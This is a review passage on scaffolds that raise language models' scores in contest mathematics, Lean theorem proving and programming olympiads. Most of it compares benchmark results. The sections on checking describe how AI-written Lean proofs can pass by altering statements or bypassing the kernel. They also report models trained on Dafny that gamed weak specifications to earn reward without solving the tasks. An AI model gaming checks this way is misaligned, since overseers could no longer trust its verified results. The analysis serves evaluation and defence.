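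GPT-4o-mini, a cheap proprietary model, writes the workflow for a new task as a Python program in a single call. Its prompt contains a short task description, the available building blocks, the guidance, and complete workflows from other tasks. Du and colleagues withheld all of the target task's search records, so GPT-4o-mini couldn't copy a workflow that AFlow had already tuned for that task.

SWIFT's MATH workflow generates three independent solutions, then uses one call to choose the most consistent and another to extract the final answer. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 46.3% to 55.1%, compared with 51.3% for AFlow's workflow. Designing it cost less than half a cent, excluding the earlier searches, which would have cost about $112.50. If those searches are included, SWIFT becomes cheaper than AFlow after about five new tasks.

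Du and colleagues altered the example workflows to find out what they contribute. Replacing the name of every building block with a random string lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks only from 82.0% to 77.1%, which suggests that the order of the steps matters much more than their labels. With no examples, MATH accuracy fell to 2.5%. GPT-4o-mini scored 46.3% with no workflow, so weak mathematical ability can't explain the drop. More likely, the generated programs failed or returned answers in a form that the grader rejected.

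### Transfer to other models, and Gemma's loss

Du and colleagues then ran SWIFT's workflows with three other models on six benchmarks. Accuracy rose in 16 of the 18 model-benchmark pairs. The table shows the results for MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, along with the average.

| Model | Weights and size | GSM8K | MATH | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | proprietary | 92.23 → 93.93 | 44.03 → 59.05 | 68.61 → 79.84 |
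| Qwen3-8B | open-weight, small | 88.44 → 92.51 | 61.11 → 66.46 | 69.42 → 79.36 |
| Gemma 3 12B | open-weight, small | 91.85 → 93.46 | 58.23 → 48.35 | 73.45 → 73.52 |

Both small models started ahead of the proprietary one on MATH and on the average of the six benchmarks, so they had no gap to close there. Grok 4.1 Fast is unlikely to be 17 points worse at competition mathematics than an 8-billion-parameter model, and its bare MATH score may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. If so, part of SWIFT's gain comes from better formatting. Some of the other gains are small in absolute terms. Gemma's 2.3-point gain on HumanEval, a programming test, amounts to three problems out of 131.

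Gemma's drop on MATH, 48 problems out of 486, is too large to be chance. Du and colleagues suggest that Gemma doesn't follow instructions well enough for a workflow with so many steps, so errors build up across steps. In *The Conductor and the Engine*, Wang, Filipczuk and colleagues also name poor instruction following as one reason multi-step workflows waste computation.

But the number of steps can't fully explain Gemma's loss on MATH, because SWIFT's GSM8K workflow has the same three stages and Gemma gained 1.6 points with it. Model size isn't the problem either, because the smaller Qwen3-8B gained on MATH with the workflow that hurt Gemma.

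The two workflows differ in what the solvers pass to the voting call. For GSM8K, each solver has to return only a number, which makes the three answers easy to compare, while for MATH, each solver shows all its calculations, so the voting call has to compare three long texts. Du and colleagues found that this kind of voting fails on computer programs, where two correct answers rarely look alike, and that the voting call sometimes blends several programs into one that doesn't work. Long mathematical solutions could cause similar problems.

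A useless vote wouldn't explain a ten-point drop, because picking one of the three solutions at random should do about as well as producing a single solution. Gemma must have lost right answers after finding them, or written worse solutions with the workflow's instructions than without them. The last call is one likely place to lose right answers, because it receives the chosen solution but not the original problem, and must return only the answer in a LaTeX box.

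The proposed explanation may well be right in a narrower form, in which Gemma fails at one particular handover between steps. Checking the intermediate outputs would settle this. If two of the three solutions were often right when the final answer was wrong, the fault lies in the vote or the extraction. Replacing the extraction call with a few lines of code would then be an easy fix.

A skeleton can also carry over assumptions from the tasks it was originally used for. One puzzle gives the prices of an orange (18), a pineapple (27) and a grape (15), and asks for the price of a mango. The answer is 15, because each letter in a fruit's name costs 3. SWIFT's workflow, modelled on ordinary arithmetic problems, looked for a relationship between the prices and answered 20.

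Rearranging a workflow's steps helps little when the model can't do the underlying mathematics. On 48 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, SWIFT's most elaborate workflow, which included running code, raised GPT-4o-mini from four correct answers to seven. Du and colleagues call this limit a reasoning ceiling.

### Training has overtaken the prompts

Developers have since raised that ceiling by training models to reason at length before answering. These models recall related facts, check their work and backtrack within one long chain of thought, without a tool call. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), switching on the thinking mode of the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B added 51.9 points on AIME 2024. The cognitive tools added at most 21 points to any model. In OpenAI's tests, its small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored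 96.0% on AIME 2024 with tools, slightly above its larger proprietary model o3 at 95.2%.

An even smaller example is VibeThinker-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. The paper *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, averaged over 64 attempts at each problem. DeepSeek V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, scored 94.2%, and the proprietary Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.1%. On AIME 2025, VibeThinker-3B scored 91.4%. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports 74.4% on the same contest for the model's predecessor, which had half as many parameters.

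Stronger models wrote several worked solutions to each training problem, and filters removed those with wrong answers. VibeThinker first learned to imitate the remaining solutions. It then trained by attempting mathematics, programming and science problems with checkable answers, with extra weight on problems it solved about half the time. The model is unlikely to have achieved its results by memorising test questions, because 123 of its 128 first submissions in LeetCode programming contests from April and May 2026 also passed.

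Xu and colleagues also built a claim-checking scaffold for VibeThinker. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem and picks out five key claims from each. It then tries to confirm or refute every claim. A solution with *m* surviving claims gets a weight of (*m*/5)^5, and the answer with the largest total weight wins. One failed claim cuts a solution's weight from 1 to 0.33, so one solution with no failed claims narrowly outweighs three solutions that agree on another answer but have one failed claim each.

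This raised the AIME 2026 score from 94.3% to 97.1%, which is less than one extra problem out of 30, but there was little room for improvement. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 harder olympiad problems, the score rose from 76.4% to 80.6%, and on a 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament it rose from 89.3% to 95.4%. So scaffolds can still help a well-trained small model. It is uncertain how much the claims contribute, because the published results don't include a plain majority vote over the same 32 solutions.

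The objection is therefore right about using these prompts to get high scores in contest mathematics. A small model trained to reason is a better starting point for that purpose. The prompts are still useful for models without such training, and they don't require worked solutions from a stronger model.

The claim that VibeThinker matches frontier models also needs some care, because the large models' scores come from published reports and leaderboards. None of those models had the claim-checking scaffold, so the four-way comparison is missing again. The mathematics comparison also uses Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, while the LeetCode comparison includes their successors, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, VibeThinker scored 70.2%, or 72.9% with claim checking, against 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Xu and colleagues think that reasoning fits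 into few parameters while broad knowledge does not. Claim checking can't do much about missing knowledge, because the same model makes and checks each claim.

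## Formal proofs in Lean with review, retrieval and a proof checker

VibeThinker has to check its own claims, but if a model writes its proof in a formal language, an ordinary program can check every step.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. In Lean, the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even looks like this:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
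    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that if the natural numbers *a* and *b* are both even, so is *a* + *b*. The proof goes after `:=`, and `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. One way to prove the statement is to use the definition of even. If *a* = *m* + *m* and *b* = *n* + *n*, then *a* + *b* = (*m* + *n*) + (*m* + *n*). Another is to find the theorem `Even.add` in Mathlib, Lean's main library of proved theorems, and write `exact Even.add ha hb`. The second proof is shorter, but it fails if the theorem's name isn't exactly right, so many scaffolds include a library search.

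Lean turns a proof into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every one. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively in this way, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed before it. A scaffold can therefore sample from an unreliable model until a proof passes. Nobody has to read the proofs, but a person still has to check that the statement is right.

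AI-written proofs need extra precautions because a Lean file can compile without proving the intended theorem. It may depend on a lemma that still contains `sorry`, add a false axiom, prove a slightly different theorem, or use Lean's programming features to bypass the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones, and recommends Comparator for high-risk cases. Comparator takes a trusted file with the statement and an untrusted file with the proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that it compiles both in a sandbox, confirms that the two statements are identical, allows only permitted axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

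The kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a missing check and reports that Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after receiving the report. The flaw could be exploited even through Comparator, but only by code that sent a specially built definition straight to the kernel, according to the release note for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Since October, Lean has shipped with four additional kernels, one of which has a machine-checked consistency proof (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). If someone runs all the kernels, a false proof would now have to get past several independent programs.

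### One problem through Humanize Olympiad Agents

In *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built HOA, an open workflow centered on this kind of checking. It runs several sessions of a model in different roles. One of its published examples concerns G₂, a 14-dimensional algebraic structure that describes a type of symmetry. The task was to prove how the product of two copies of one of G₂'s representations breaks up into parts that cannot be split further.

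A worker session starts with the problem, the available tools and the criteria for acceptance, and writes a Lean file. When it lacks a fact, it sends a specific query to a wiki of lemmas that earlier runs have proved. In the G₂ run, the worker found three useful records: a construction of the 14-dimensional structure, a construction of a 64-dimensional representation, and a classification of the fourteen types of part that can occur. It used all three directly in its final theorem instead of proving them again.

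A separate reviewer session then examines a read-only copy of the file. It is given the original problem and a summary of the round, but not the worker's reasoning, which makes it less likely to repeat the worker's mistakes. The reviewer either accepts the file or returns a list of findings, each with a location, the evidence and the smallest repair. Comparator checks the file against the trusted statement. If either check fails, the worker gets the findings and error messages and starts another round.

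The G₂ proof passed Comparator with two different kernels. After a proof passes, another session extracts the reusable lemmas and adds them to the wiki with their exact Lean statements, the imports they need and a note of where they came from.

Comparator would reject a wrong proof with or without a reviewer, so for Lean problems the reviewer's main value must be its advice. The reviewer can notice, for example, that the worker keeps trying to prove a false statement.

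### The four-way comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested four models on the first 50 problems of PutnamBench, which has 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, written in Lean. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, is proprietary, and its size is unpublished. The other three are very large open-weight models. The "bare model" answers in a single call without tools. The "coding agent" is the same model in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, which lets it read files, run code and check intermediate results.

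| Model | Parameters | Bare model | Coding agent | Full HOA workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | unpublished | 3 | 46 | 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1 | 4 | 47 |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 0 | 4 | 13 |

Kimi K3 in the full workflow solved 47 of 50 problems, one more than GPT-5.6 Sol in the ordinary agent. This is the usual comparison, and it is unequal because only the open-weight model gets the full workflow. Here GPT-5.6 Sol was also tested in the full workflow and solved all 50, so its lead over Kimi K3 shrank from 42 problems when both used the ordinary agent to 3.

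The gap of 3 may understate the remaining difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol had no room to improve. The bare models' scores are similarly close at the bottom of the scale, where they differ by only two problems even though the models differ greatly in what they can do with tools. Lean-Eval, a harder test made up of research-level theorems, would be suitable because GPT-5.6 Sol with HOA solved 251 of its 304 problems, but Zhang and colleagues report no Kimi K3 score for it. They also call the results in the table provisional. GPT-5.6 Sol was no longer OpenAI's newest model in October 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was available.

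The other two open-weight models stayed far behind, but their low scores may be due more to Codex and HOA than to the models. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 8% of the problems as a coding agent and 26% in the full workflow. Its much smaller sibling, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved 54.5% of 200 random PutnamBench problems with just a Lean compiler and a library search, and 75.6% of the whole benchmark in the *Goedel-Architect* workflow (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026). The problems differ, and the 54.5% allowed up to 32 attempts each, but V4 Pro is unlikely to be that much worse at Lean. OpenAI made both Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol, so Codex may suit that model better than the others. If so, Kimi K3's score of 4 is also too low, and part of its rise to 47 came from fixing a poor match between model and harness.

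Zhang and colleagues did not equalise running time or tokens, and they acknowledge that this could affect the comparison. One of their experiments suggests that more time alone isn't enough. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 150 hours in each setup on 100 Lean-Eval problems. The ordinary agent stopped improving after about 30 hours with 34 solved, while HOA reached 63. For Kimi K3, a better control would be to restart the ordinary agent from scratch until it had used as many tokens as HOA, and let Comparator pick out any correct proof. That would separate the benefit of review and the wiki from the benefit of repeated attempts.

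The wiki also complicates the comparison. It grows as problems are solved, which can help with later ones, and the paper does not specify whether each model had its own wiki. If Kimi K3 could use lemmas that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved, some of its 47 solutions would be partly due to the stronger model.

### Results on the 2026 olympiads

The same four models took the 2026 international olympiads in informatics (IOI), mathematics (IMO), physics (IPhO) and chemistry (IChO). The table gives the ordinary agent's scores first, then the full workflow's.

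| Model | IOI (of 600) | IMO (of 6) | IPhO (of 30) | IChO (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 562 → 600 | 6 → 6 | 30 → 30 | 87.8 → 97.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 400 → 600 | 4 → 6 | 30 → 30 | 65.0 → 97.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 249 → 428 | 2 → 4 | 28.3 → 29.9 | 54.8 → 58.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 347 → 411 | 4 → 4 | 28.4 → 28.8 | 58.7 → 60.7 |

Only the IMO scores depend entirely on Lean, since Comparator had to accept a solution for it to count. The IOI programs were scored on hidden tests. A language model graded the physics and chemistry answers against the official marking schemes, and humans checked the grades.

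Kimi K3 again caught up with GPT-5.6 Sol. In chemistry, the one contest where neither reached the maximum, they finished 0.1 points apart. The chemistry wiki came from textbooks, websites and olympiad problems outside the test, so it gave the models new knowledge as well as bringing out what they already knew. But GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only 4 and 2 points in chemistry, so Kimi K3 must have been much better at using something in the workflow, whether the wiki or the reviewer's advice. The physics scores are little help in judging HOA, because every model was already within two points of the maximum without it.

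HOA is therefore evidence that a workflow can let an open-weight model match a proprietary one, but none of the open-weight models tested is small.

### What compiler feedback adds

HOA changes many things at once, but other experiments remove or add one part at a time. Their results consistently show that access to Lean's error messages matters most.

Models are much better at mathematics than at writing Lean without help. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice et al., 2025) cites an estimate that reasoning models could solve about 83% of PutnamBench in ordinary prose, at a time when the best public Lean models solved 13%. Even giving a model a correct written proof doesn't help much. *LEAP* (Kung, Song et al., 2026) tested this by asking Gemini 3.1 Pro, a proprietary model, to translate correct written proofs of olympiad problems into Lean in one go. With 128 such attempts per problem, it solved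 20% of the easier set and 3.3% of the harder one, exactly as many as without the written proofs.

*AutoformBench* (2026) reports the most direct test, which removed both ways of running Lean but kept the agent's other tools. The number of problems solved fell from between 36 and 45 to 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, both proprietary models.

In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) started with Claude Opus 4.5 alone and added parts to it. They tested on 100 random PutnamBench problems. Several frontier models without any added parts each solved only about 5% of the problems in 20 independent attempts. Of the parts added, the largest gain came from letting the model revise its last attempt after reading the errors.

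Memory came second. When the model saw only its last attempt, it tended to repeat older mistakes. Requena and colleagues tried showing it the last five attempts, but it did better when it kept short notes on what it had learned, proving 7% more theorems at 20% lower cost.

Stronger models gained more from this scaffold than weaker ones, whereas Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol converged. The two results are consistent if HOA's stronger model had already reached the maximum. Not all of the difference came from mathematical ability. Importing outdated or nonexistent library files caused a third of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and over half of Gemini 3 Flash's, but only about 1% or less of the Claude models' errors.

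### What decomposition and review add

Goedel-Architect gives the clearest evidence on decomposition, because Chung and colleagues used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, throughout. The model is open-weight but large, with 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. On the same 200 PutnamBench problems, it solved 6.5% by writing whole proofs, 54.5% with the compiler and library search, and 76% with the full workflow. Extra computation can't explain the full workflow's advantage, because the tools alone needed several times as many tokens to reach a comparable score.

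It starts with a blueprint, a graph of lemmas that together imply the theorem. Separate calls try to prove the lemmas in parallel. When one fails, the model revises the graph, keeping the lemmas it has already proved. The first blueprint was enough to solve 200 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, and up to sixteen rounds of revision raised the total to 508.

Disproving a lemma can be more useful than failing to prove it, because the counterexample can show how to fix the blueprint. In one Putnam problem, *n*^*c* is a whole number for every positive integer *n*, and the task is to show that *c* must be a non-negative integer. The blueprint included a lemma claiming that all functions that never decrease and satisfy *f*(*mn*) = *f*(*m*)*f*(*n*) must be powers of *n*. The model proved in Lean that the function that is always zero is a counterexample. The next blueprint added the condition *f*(1)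 = 1, which rules that function out. The model disproved at least one of its lemmas in 292 of the 672 problems.

Nobody has to check the lemmas by hand, because a false lemma cannot be proved and a true but useless one won't help prove the theorem, whose statement is fixed.

Decomposition helps with software too. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) presents a scaffold that splits writing and proving a correct program into subgoals and repairs the parts that fail. With the same base model, the scaffold solved 69.2% of a pilot set, compared with 46.2% for repeatedly repairing the whole proof. Those percentages match 9 and 6 tasks out of 13, so the pilot may have been tiny. On a larger benchmark, the scaffold solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks, but its results on tasks from a real cryptography library were weak. *LLVM Translation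 Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) concerns proofs that a compiler's optimisations are correct. Removing the scaffold there reduced the number of successful proofs from 60 out of 60 to 47.

Splitting a problem can also be circular. Kung and colleagues describe a run of their workflow, LEAP, that unfolded the definitions in a goal, folded them back, and produced a "new" lemma identical to the original goal. Lean accepted the split because any statement implies itself. LEAP normally has a model review each split and reject those that don't make the problem easier. Without the reviewer, it failed on one hard Putnam problem eight times in a row, whereas the full system solved it within two attempts. This supports HOA's use of a reviewer, though the evidence comes from only one problem.

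The evidence is better for sharing lemmas between proof attempts. When Kung and colleagues turned sharing off, LEAP solved 22 of 30 easier olympiad problems instead of 25, and 12 of 30 harder ones instead of 17.

### What retrieval adds

Library search seems to matter less than feedback or decomposition. Requena and colleagues found that library search improved their agent, but by less than revision or memory did. Varambally and colleagues removed library search from Hilbert, which combines a general model with a specialised Lean model. Hilbert's score on MiniF2F, a set of 244 school competition problems in Lean, fell from 99.2% to 97.9%, or three fewer problems solved.

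The scores are so close to 100% that the amount of compute used is more informative. With a 32-billion-parameter Lean model, Hilbert's general model used 4.0 million tokens on a typical hard problem without retrieval and 2.3 million with it. It could often reach the same result without retrieval by trial and error, but it took longer. With a 7-billion-parameter Lean model, retrieval saved only about a tenth of the general model's tokens, although it reduced calls to the Lean model by nearly a third.

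Neither experiment shows how much HOA's wiki contributed. Mathlib contains general theorems, while the wiki can hold a lemma that already proves much of the next problem, as in the G₂ proof.

### Small models in these workflows

Hilbert is the best place to look for evidence about small models because it uses one to write Lean proofs. This is either Goedel-Prover-V2-32B or DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, both open-weight and trained specifically for the task. The small model first tries to prove the theorem four times. If it fails, a general model writes an informal proof and turns it into a Lean outline with gaps. The small model tries to fill each gap, then the general model tries those that are left. Hilbert splits any gap that still remains into smaller ones, up to five levels deep.

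With the proprietary Gemini 2.5 Pro as the general model, the 7B model's MiniF2F score rose from 61.3% to 98.4% and the 32B model's from 74.6% to 99.2%. The choice of small model hardly mattered in the end. The choice of general model mattered enormously:

| System | PutnamBench problems solved |
|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B alone, correcting its own errors, 184 attempts | 86 of 644 |
| Hilbert with the same 32B model and gpt-oss-120b | 88 of 660 |
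| Hilbert with the same 32B model and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 462 of 660 |

gpt-oss-120b is a large open-weight model from OpenAI. With it, the whole apparatus did no better than the small model working alone with many attempts. So the 462 isn't evidence that a small model can match a frontier model, because a frontier model of the time planned the proofs and wrote some of them.

An open-weight model can now do that planning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash filled every role in Goedel-Architect's 75.6% run, and adding prose outlines written by the same DeepSeek family raised the score to 88.8%, with up to four attempts per problem. Some harder problems still needed help from a stronger model. Chung and colleagues ran the workflow 4 to 12 times on each of nine such problems without success, then solved all nine after giving it written proofs from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

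Small Lean models may also be less able to use error messages. Kung and colleagues let two models revise a single attempt up to 20 times on the 30 easier olympiad problems. With revision, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 problems, compared with 6 in 128 independent attempts, while Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 2, compared with 3. They conclude that the small model doesn't benefit from feedback, but 21 tries are far fewer than 128, and a difference of one problem is weak evidence. Varambally and colleagues list more encouraging results for MiniF2F, where the 32B model scored 92.6% in 1,024 attempts with error correction and 92.2% in 8,192 attempts without it. Each corrected attempt can take several calls, but the small model clearly made some use of the messages.

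A more plausible limit is the range of jobs a workflow requires. *MerLean-Prover* (2026), which describes a simple open harness, reports that the harness still solves some problems with smaller models. But the model has to propose useful lemmas, repair Lean code and judge whether the mathematics is right, and a model trained only to write short Lean proofs may manage only the code repair. None of these experiments shows a small model doing all three jobs well enough to match a frontier model on Putnam problems.

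### Errors that the checker cannot catch

Everything so far assumes that the Lean statement accurately expresses the original problem. The kernel has no access to that problem, so it will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

Subtraction is a common source of errors in Lean because natural numbers start at 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) used this to write a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In effect, it replaced *p* + *q* = *n* with (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy this equation for every even number from 6 upwards, which makes the proof trivial. The proof passed all six kernel checks in an online version of Comparator. More kernels would not help, because the proof is valid,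 but testing *n* = 20 shows that the statement is wrong, since 3 + 3 is not 20.

Honest mistakes of this kind are common. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that the maintainers of a collection of open problems in Lean have corrected 291 faulty statements. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives examples from well-known tests, including a problem that asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal. The Lean version leaves out the equality cases, so a system can get full credit without finding them.

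In a four-way comparison, every model is tested on the same statements, so such a fault doesn't directly favour one of them. It can still make the gap between weak and strong models look smaller, because both will solve a problem that the fault has made easy.

The danger is greater when a model trains against the checker. Tan trained open-weight models to write verified programs in Dafny, another language with automatic proof checking, and their average reward for passing the checker rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But many of the specifications were too weak, and the models had learned to satisfy them without solving the intended tasks. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the models revise their answers, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

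A correct Lean proof also doesn't show that a written proof published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the two versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found that the Lean argument does not correspond to the written one. An AI that translates prose into Lean can replace a faulty step with a valid one. The formal theorem is then still proved, but anyone relying on the written argument has to check it separately.

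## Sampling many answers and choosing one at programming and mathematics olympiads

Lean can check every proof a scaffold produces, so failed attempts waste only time and money. But at the informatics olympiad (IOI), contestants can submit at most 50 programs per problem, and at a written mathematics contest they hand in one proof. A scaffold can still generate thousands of answers, but it has to choose which to submit.

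### GenCluster: thousands of programs and 50 submissions

IOI 2025 had six problems worth 100 points each, divided into 39 separately scored subtasks. The gold threshold was 438.3 points. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes GenCluster, a scaffold that handles each subtask separately in four stages.

1. *Generation.* The model writes up to 5,000 C++ programs, and the scaffold discards any that don't compile.
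2. *Grouping by behaviour.* The model writes 100 programs that generate random test inputs and 100 validators that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The scaffold keeps an input if at least 75% of the validators accept it, and stops when it has 100. It then runs every candidate on all of them and groups the candidates whose outputs are identical.
3. *Tournament.* Each group enters the program with the longest reasoning behind it. This program plays ten matches against randomly chosen groups. In each match, the model reads both programs and picks the better one. The number of wins determines a group's rank.
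4. *Submission.* The scaffold starts with the last subtask, usually the hardest, and submits one program from each group in order of rank. It moves on when a subtask has full marks, and stops after 50 submissions per problem.

Nobody knows the right outputs for the generated inputs, so the tests can only show that two programs differ. The tournament is used to decide which one is right.

With gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, the score rose with each increase in the number of programs per subtask, from 332.27 with 50 programs, through runs with 100, 500 and 1,000, to 446.75 with 5,000. The last score was the first gold-level IOI score with an open-weight model and would have placed 26th. It was only 8 points above the gold threshold and came from a single run, so a repeat might have missed gold.

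Samadi and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing from the same 5,000 programs per subtask:

| Method of choosing submissions | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
| Random choice | 300.10 |
| Groups whose outputs agree most with other programs | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with a random program from each group | 406.49 |
| Full GenCluster | 446.75 |

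The four methods without a tournament all scored lower with 5,000 programs than GenCluster did with 50. Extra samples help little if the scaffold can't identify the good ones. Voting worked well for MAKER because the right move nearly always had the most votes, but on hard IOI subtasks the right programs are a small minority.

No selection method can beat the score with unlimited submissions, which is pass@k with partial credit. Samadi and colleagues found that GenCluster came fairly close to that score with 50 programs, but the gap widened as the pool grew. The best program was in one of the 50 top-ranked groups for 35 of the 39 subtasks, but a problem's subtasks have to share its 50 submissions. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports the same weakness in another scaffold, where choosing programs with a model judge did far worse on IOI 2025 than choosing them by their true scores.

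Three other open-weight models (gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B) could not have reached gold even with 5,000 programs per subtask and unlimited submissions. Size was again a poor predictor of performance, because the small gpt-oss-20b overtook the two larger models when it had enough samples and could reason at length.

OpenAI's system scored 533.29 at the same contest, which would have placed sixth. That is 86.5 points more than GenCluster, and about half of the difference comes from one problem, where GenCluster got 22 points and OpenAI 65. OpenAI has not disclosed its method or how much computation it used, and nobody ran its model in GenCluster, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the model and how much to the scaffold. GenCluster used a lot of computation, about 7.3 billion tokens to write the programs and as many again for the tournament.

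### A small model trained for the same contest

A year later, much of the same NVIDIA team reached gold with a small open-weight model and far fewer programs. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) starts from Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 30 billion parameters and activates 3 billion. The team trained it on 1.2 million worked solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then rewarded it for programs that passed all tests.

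The GenCorrect scaffold uses the contest's grader for feedback as well as for the final score. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs per problem, and the scaffold submits ten that differ as much as possible. The next prompt includes the subtask scores so far and three earlier programs, chosen partly to cover the remaining gaps. The whole contest takes at most 6,000 programs, compared with 195,000 for GenCluster.

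| IOI 2025 score | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| One program per problem | 130 | 291 |
| Best of 200, unlimited submissions | 272 | 461 |
| GenCorrect, 50 submissions per problem | – | 468 |

The trained model scored higher with one program than the original did with its best of 200, so training raised the score slightly more than 200 attempts with perfect selection did. The original model's score with GenCorrect is missing. For the trained model, GenCorrect scored close to the best of 200, which suggests that the original would have stayed well below gold with GenCorrect. It might have done even worse than this comparison suggests, because the training data included examples of improving an earlier solution, which GenCorrect requires.

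Other small models have had similar results. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that another model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, scored 439.28 points with up to 2,000 generations per subtask, one point above the gold threshold, and 507.66 with up to 5,000. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that an earlier 14-billion-parameter model scored 343.37, a silver-level result.

Feedback helped a large model more than the small one. Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model that Ficek and colleagues also trained, was 17 points behind the small model after GenCorrect's first round but 34 points ahead after the fifth. A version adapted for IOI 2026 ran live during the contest on up to 760 GPUs and scored 535.4, more than the best human's 498.27 but less than Kimi K3's 600 in HOA.

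### Nomos and the model it was trained from

Putnam contestants cannot have a proof graded before handing it in, so Nous Research's *Nomos* scaffold uses one model to both solve the problems and judge the solutions. It runs up to 32 workers in parallel. Each worker takes the problem with the fewest perfect scores so far, writes a proof, and scores it out of 7. The workers continue until every problem has four perfect scores or time is nearly up.

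The scaffold then discards some proofs and groups the rest by their conclusion. The model chooses the group whose conclusion it judges correct, even if another group is larger. The proofs in that group are then compared in pairs, and the winner of each comparison advances until one proof is left.

Nous Research built the scaffold for Nomos 1, a small open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Nomos 1 scored 87 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam problems. Its starting point, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, scored 24 under the same conditions, according to Nous Research's *nomos-1*. VentureBeat reports that a former top-200 Putnam contestant graded the anonymised proofs. The contest took place three days before the model's release, so the problems are unlikely to have been in the training data.

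Because both models used the same scaffold, training must account for the 63-point gap. But the comparison doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed to Nomos 1's score, because it includes no run of either model without the scaffold.

Training and scaffolding may also depend on each other, because the model has to mark its own proofs, choose a group and compare finalists. A model that judges proofs badly could throw away good ones, so training may have helped Nomos 1 choose proofs as well as write them. The scaffold already allows different models for solving and judging, so an easy test would be to have Qwen write the proofs and Nomos 1 judge them, then swap the roles.

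Nous Research said that 87 points would have ranked second among 3,988 contestants, but it was using the 2024 results. In the official 2025 results, published in the Mathematical Association of America's *2025 Putnam Announcement of Winners* (2026), 87 points ranks 10th out of 4,329 and 24 points ranks 597th. The best AI systems also did better than Nomos 1. AxiomProver, which writes its proofs in Lean, solved all 12 problems, eight of them within the exam time, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026).

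### Repairing a proof instead of replacing it

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a loop that revises proofs, which Nomos never does. The model writes a solution and then tries to improve it. A verifier with a separate prompt lists the problems it finds, divided into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a step may be true but needs more support. The model can review this list to remove false alarms before it corrects the proof. The loop accepts a proof only after it passes the verifier five times, and abandons one that keeps having serious problems.

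The loop solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems, a gold-level result, with each of three frontier models of the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The evaluation project MathArena had given the same models 32 attempts per problem and let each choose the best of its own answers. They scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% of the points, respectively.

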